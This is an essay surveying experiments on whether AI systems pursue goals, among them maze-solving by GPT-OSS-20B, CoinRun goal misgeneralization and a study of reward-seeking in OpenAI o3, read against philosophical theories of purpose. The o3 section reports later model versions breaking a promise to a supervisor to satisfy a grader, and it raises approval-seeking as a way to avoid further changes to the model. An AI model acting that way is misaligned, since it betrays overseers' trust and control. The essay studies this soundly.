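A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or may be wrong about where it is, and its movements alone may not tell us which. With a neural network, researchers can study the internal workings as well as the behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download and run.

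### Finding the way through a maze

The model had to reach a goal square in a maze drawn with text symbols. It could see the whole maze, and at each step it wrote out some reasoning before moving up, down, left or right. The share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell as the researchers enlarged the maze, from 97.3% in 7-by-7 mazes to 78.7% in 15-by-15 mazes. It also fell as they added walls, from 100% with none to 66.6% with the most.

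Those figures mainly reflect ability. Changes that leave the difficulty the same are better evidence of what the model was pursuing. Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected the mazes and swapped the start with the goal. None of this made a significant difference, so the model was not simply heading for a favourite corner. They also added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, "reach the goal square" does not completely describe what it was pursuing.

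The researchers looked inside the model with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers the network computes as it works. They trained the probe to predict what was in each square of the maze. It was right about 70% of the time and placed the model and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the map built from the probe's predictions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on that map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze. Many of the model's errors may therefore reflect an inaccurate internal map of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

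The two kinds of evidence broadly agree, but the internal evidence adds less than it seems to. In mazes of every size, the real maze predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Depending on the size of the maze, 61% to 87% of the moves that were wrong on the map were right in the real maze. The probe may be recovering only a blurred copy of better information. Besides, a system can represent the exit's location without aiming for it, just as a museum guard can know where the exit is without trying to leave.

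Another probe came closer to measuring the model's aims by predicting its next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time when it used activations recorded after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for random guessing. With activations recorded before the reasoning, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a low standard, though, because a route often continues in the same direction for several squares.

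Finally, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run in which the goal or the starting point was elsewhere. Replacing the activations in one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer always did, but that is close to showing the model a different maze. The experiment therefore does not show which of the decoded information, if any, the model uses to choose its moves.

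### From information to action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that a language model sometimes fails to act on information it has. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and chose that direction anyway. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision, its choice had nearly always settled already, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. What a model writes about its aims is therefore an unreliable guide to when it has decided.

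A study of a programming model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, provides better evidence that an internal state can direct behaviour. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) asked the model to write programs that carry out several steps in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They found 122 "attention heads", components that bring in information from earlier in the text, whose output revealed the next step before the model began to write it. When they copied this output into a run in another programming language, the model wrote code for the copied step in the new language about 87% of the time on average.

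This is plasticity in the system-property theorist's sense, because the same internal state led to the same result by different means. However, the model could mostly still carry out the next step when the researchers stopped the 122 heads from reading the task, so those heads are not the only route. Its performance fell sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues also note that models of this size do not reliably overcome unexpected obstacles, so the evidence for persistence is weaker.

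In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) tried to build a probe for goal-directedness itself. They reasoned that a system rewarded rarely has to look further ahead than one rewarded at every step. To imitate this difference in a language model, they trained versions of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, correcting some versions on every token of an answer and others on just one token chosen at random. A classifier learned to distinguish the versions by their activations. It also ranked versions trained on a different set of problems in the expected order.

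But correcting fewer tokens does not make a model look further ahead. Both versions learned only to predict a given text, so by Butlin's test this training gave neither of them a goal. The classifier may have detected only how much correction each version had received. Rajcic and Søgaard add that different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that detects it in one may miss it in another. This is a serious problem for a universal goal detector, but not for the programming study, which tested for particular steps in a particular model.

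### Does a model do its best?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate what a model can do from how fully it uses its abilities. Their score is:

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately, then calculated its result if it did every part equally well in the whole task. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model measures well enough that its towers should average 17.4 cm, and they actually average 16.8 cm. Its score is (16.8 − 15) / (17.4 − 15) = 0.75. Because the score measures how fully a model uses its abilities, a clumsy model that does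 its best can score 1, much higher than a skilful model that doesn't.

The measurements in these tasks were noisy, so measuring each block several times gave more accurate results. All eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, took fewer measurements when they had to build something afterwards than when measuring was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and built a worse tower than it could have, although its output included a remark that it should probably measure again. A prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

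Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence. In one task, the tower collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. Except among the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild. In another task, the program replaced about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high. These are disturbances of the kind Nagel had in mind, and the models made up for them.

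The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025 on models that are well behind today's, and all the tasks involved stacking a few blocks. The score also covers only the goal given in the prompt. The researchers point out that training may have taught the models to keep their answers short or to finish quickly. A model with a low score may therefore be pursuing a different goal rather than pursuing the prompted one with little effort.

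### The coin at the end of the level

An older experiment is still the standard example of a system that learns to pursue something its makers did not intend, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a system to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded it only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it, the system still ran skilfully to the end and usually ignored the coin.

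The trained system did collect some coins on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that, in a later version of the experiment, the system got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. That small advantage may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to find out whether the system was heading for it. The system ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part that chose the moves and the part that evaluated them had learned different things, so the system as a whole may not have had a single goal.

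This result is a problem for the view that a machine's goal is simply its maker's. The makers wanted the system to get the coin and rewarded it only for that, so they had not asked for the wrong thing by mistake. Yet anyone who used their wishes to predict where the system would run would have been wrong. This is also a real case, whereas earlier arguments relied on imaginary ones, such as a weapon that hunts people its designer never meant to harm.

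An objector can reply that the makers gave the system its goal by accident, by always putting the coin in the same place. They did cause it to run to the right, but they could cause it to have that goal without having the goal themselves, just as a parent can give a child a fear of dogs without being afraid of dogs. The training history also does not settle whether the system's goal was to get the coin or to go right, because both led to the same rewards throughout training.

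It is more promising to deny that the system had a goal, and to say that perhaps it had only a habit of running right and jumping over whatever was in the way. Langosco and colleagues applied the agent-or-device calculation to a similar case, a path that leads to where the goal used to be. They found a probability of 0.9999 that it came from an agent, compared with 0.07 for a path that got stuck. But these were paths through a simple grid, not the CoinRun system's behaviour, so the habit explanation remains possible.

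Makers can still influence what a system pursues. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the system much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether a system's behaviour can be predicted from its training, using systems trained in over 100 different ways and each tested in more than 250 new environments. Such tests would be unnecessary if a system's goal were whatever its makers had in mind.

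### Pleasing the grader

Many AI companies train models with a grader, an automatic process that scores the models' answers. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please users will behave the same as one that aims for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished these aims by changing what models believed.

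The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set described how a model responded to them. If each copy then uses the marks that its documents said the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

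The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. They then examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

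In the most striking test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using that tool. This time, the invented documents described a conflict between finishing the task and being honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and the leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when these preferences were reversed | Difference |
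|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A habit of breaking promises, or of keeping them, would have produced similar rates in both copies, so neither habit explains the late version's results. This experiment comes close to testing for purpose as Richard Taylor defined it, in terms of desire and belief, since it changes the belief and measures whether the action changes accordingly.

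The late version of the model mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even when it had learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite. An objector could say that the grader also belongs to OpenAI, so the model was still serving its maker. But this would be true only if the maker's goal were whatever its software scores highly.

The evidence comes from one training run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on some tests. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. The method also does not show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

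### How rival theories read the results

| Experiment | Defender of intrinsic purpose | System-property theorist | Follower of the intentional stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Reaching the exit does the model no good, so the goal is the researchers' | The model reaches the exit from many starting points, so it is plastic | "It wants to reach the exit" predicts most moves, and mistaken beliefs may explain some errors |
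| Blocks | Nothing is at stake for the model, whether or not it takes trouble | Making up for random actions is persistence, which comes in degrees | The model may want to finish quickly as well as build well |
| Coin | Training left a habit that serves nobody | The system is directed at the right-hand side, not the coin | "It wants to go right" predicts better than "it wants the coin" |
| Grader | Approval does not keep the model in existence, so it is not a goal of the model's own | The model changes its methods to suit whatever it believes will win approval | A desire for approval, together with the implanted belief, predicts the choice |

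None of these experiments refutes the view that only a self-maintaining system can have purposes of its own, because none of them varied whether the system maintained itself. But the CoinRun result rules out one defence of that view, that every apparent goal in a machine is really its maker's. A defender can still say that the CoinRun system had no goal. That is harder to say of the late version of o3, because the defender has to explain the 78-point difference without mentioning anything the model was trying to achieve.

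System-property theorists can accept all four results, but they cannot identify a goal just from what a system does in familiar surroundings. Throughout training, the CoinRun system's behaviour fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. The theorists therefore have to define goals by what a system would do if things were different, and so they face the difficulties Tugby finds in such definitions.

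For followers of the intentional stance, the results show that some attributions are better than others, since "it wants the coin" stops predicting the agent's behaviour once the coin moves. The maze model that walked into a wall it had just reported is also awkward for them, because taking the stance means assuming that a system acts sensibly on its beliefs. Dennett allowed for occasional lapses, but if they were common, the stance would stop being useful. The programming study is consistent with his view, but it is evidence against the view that nothing inside a language model corresponds to what it is about to do.

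System-property theorists and followers of the intentional stance could make the same predictions about all four experiments. They disagree about whether a system's goal is anything more than the description that best predicts its behaviour, and testing the model in more mazes would not settle that disagreement.
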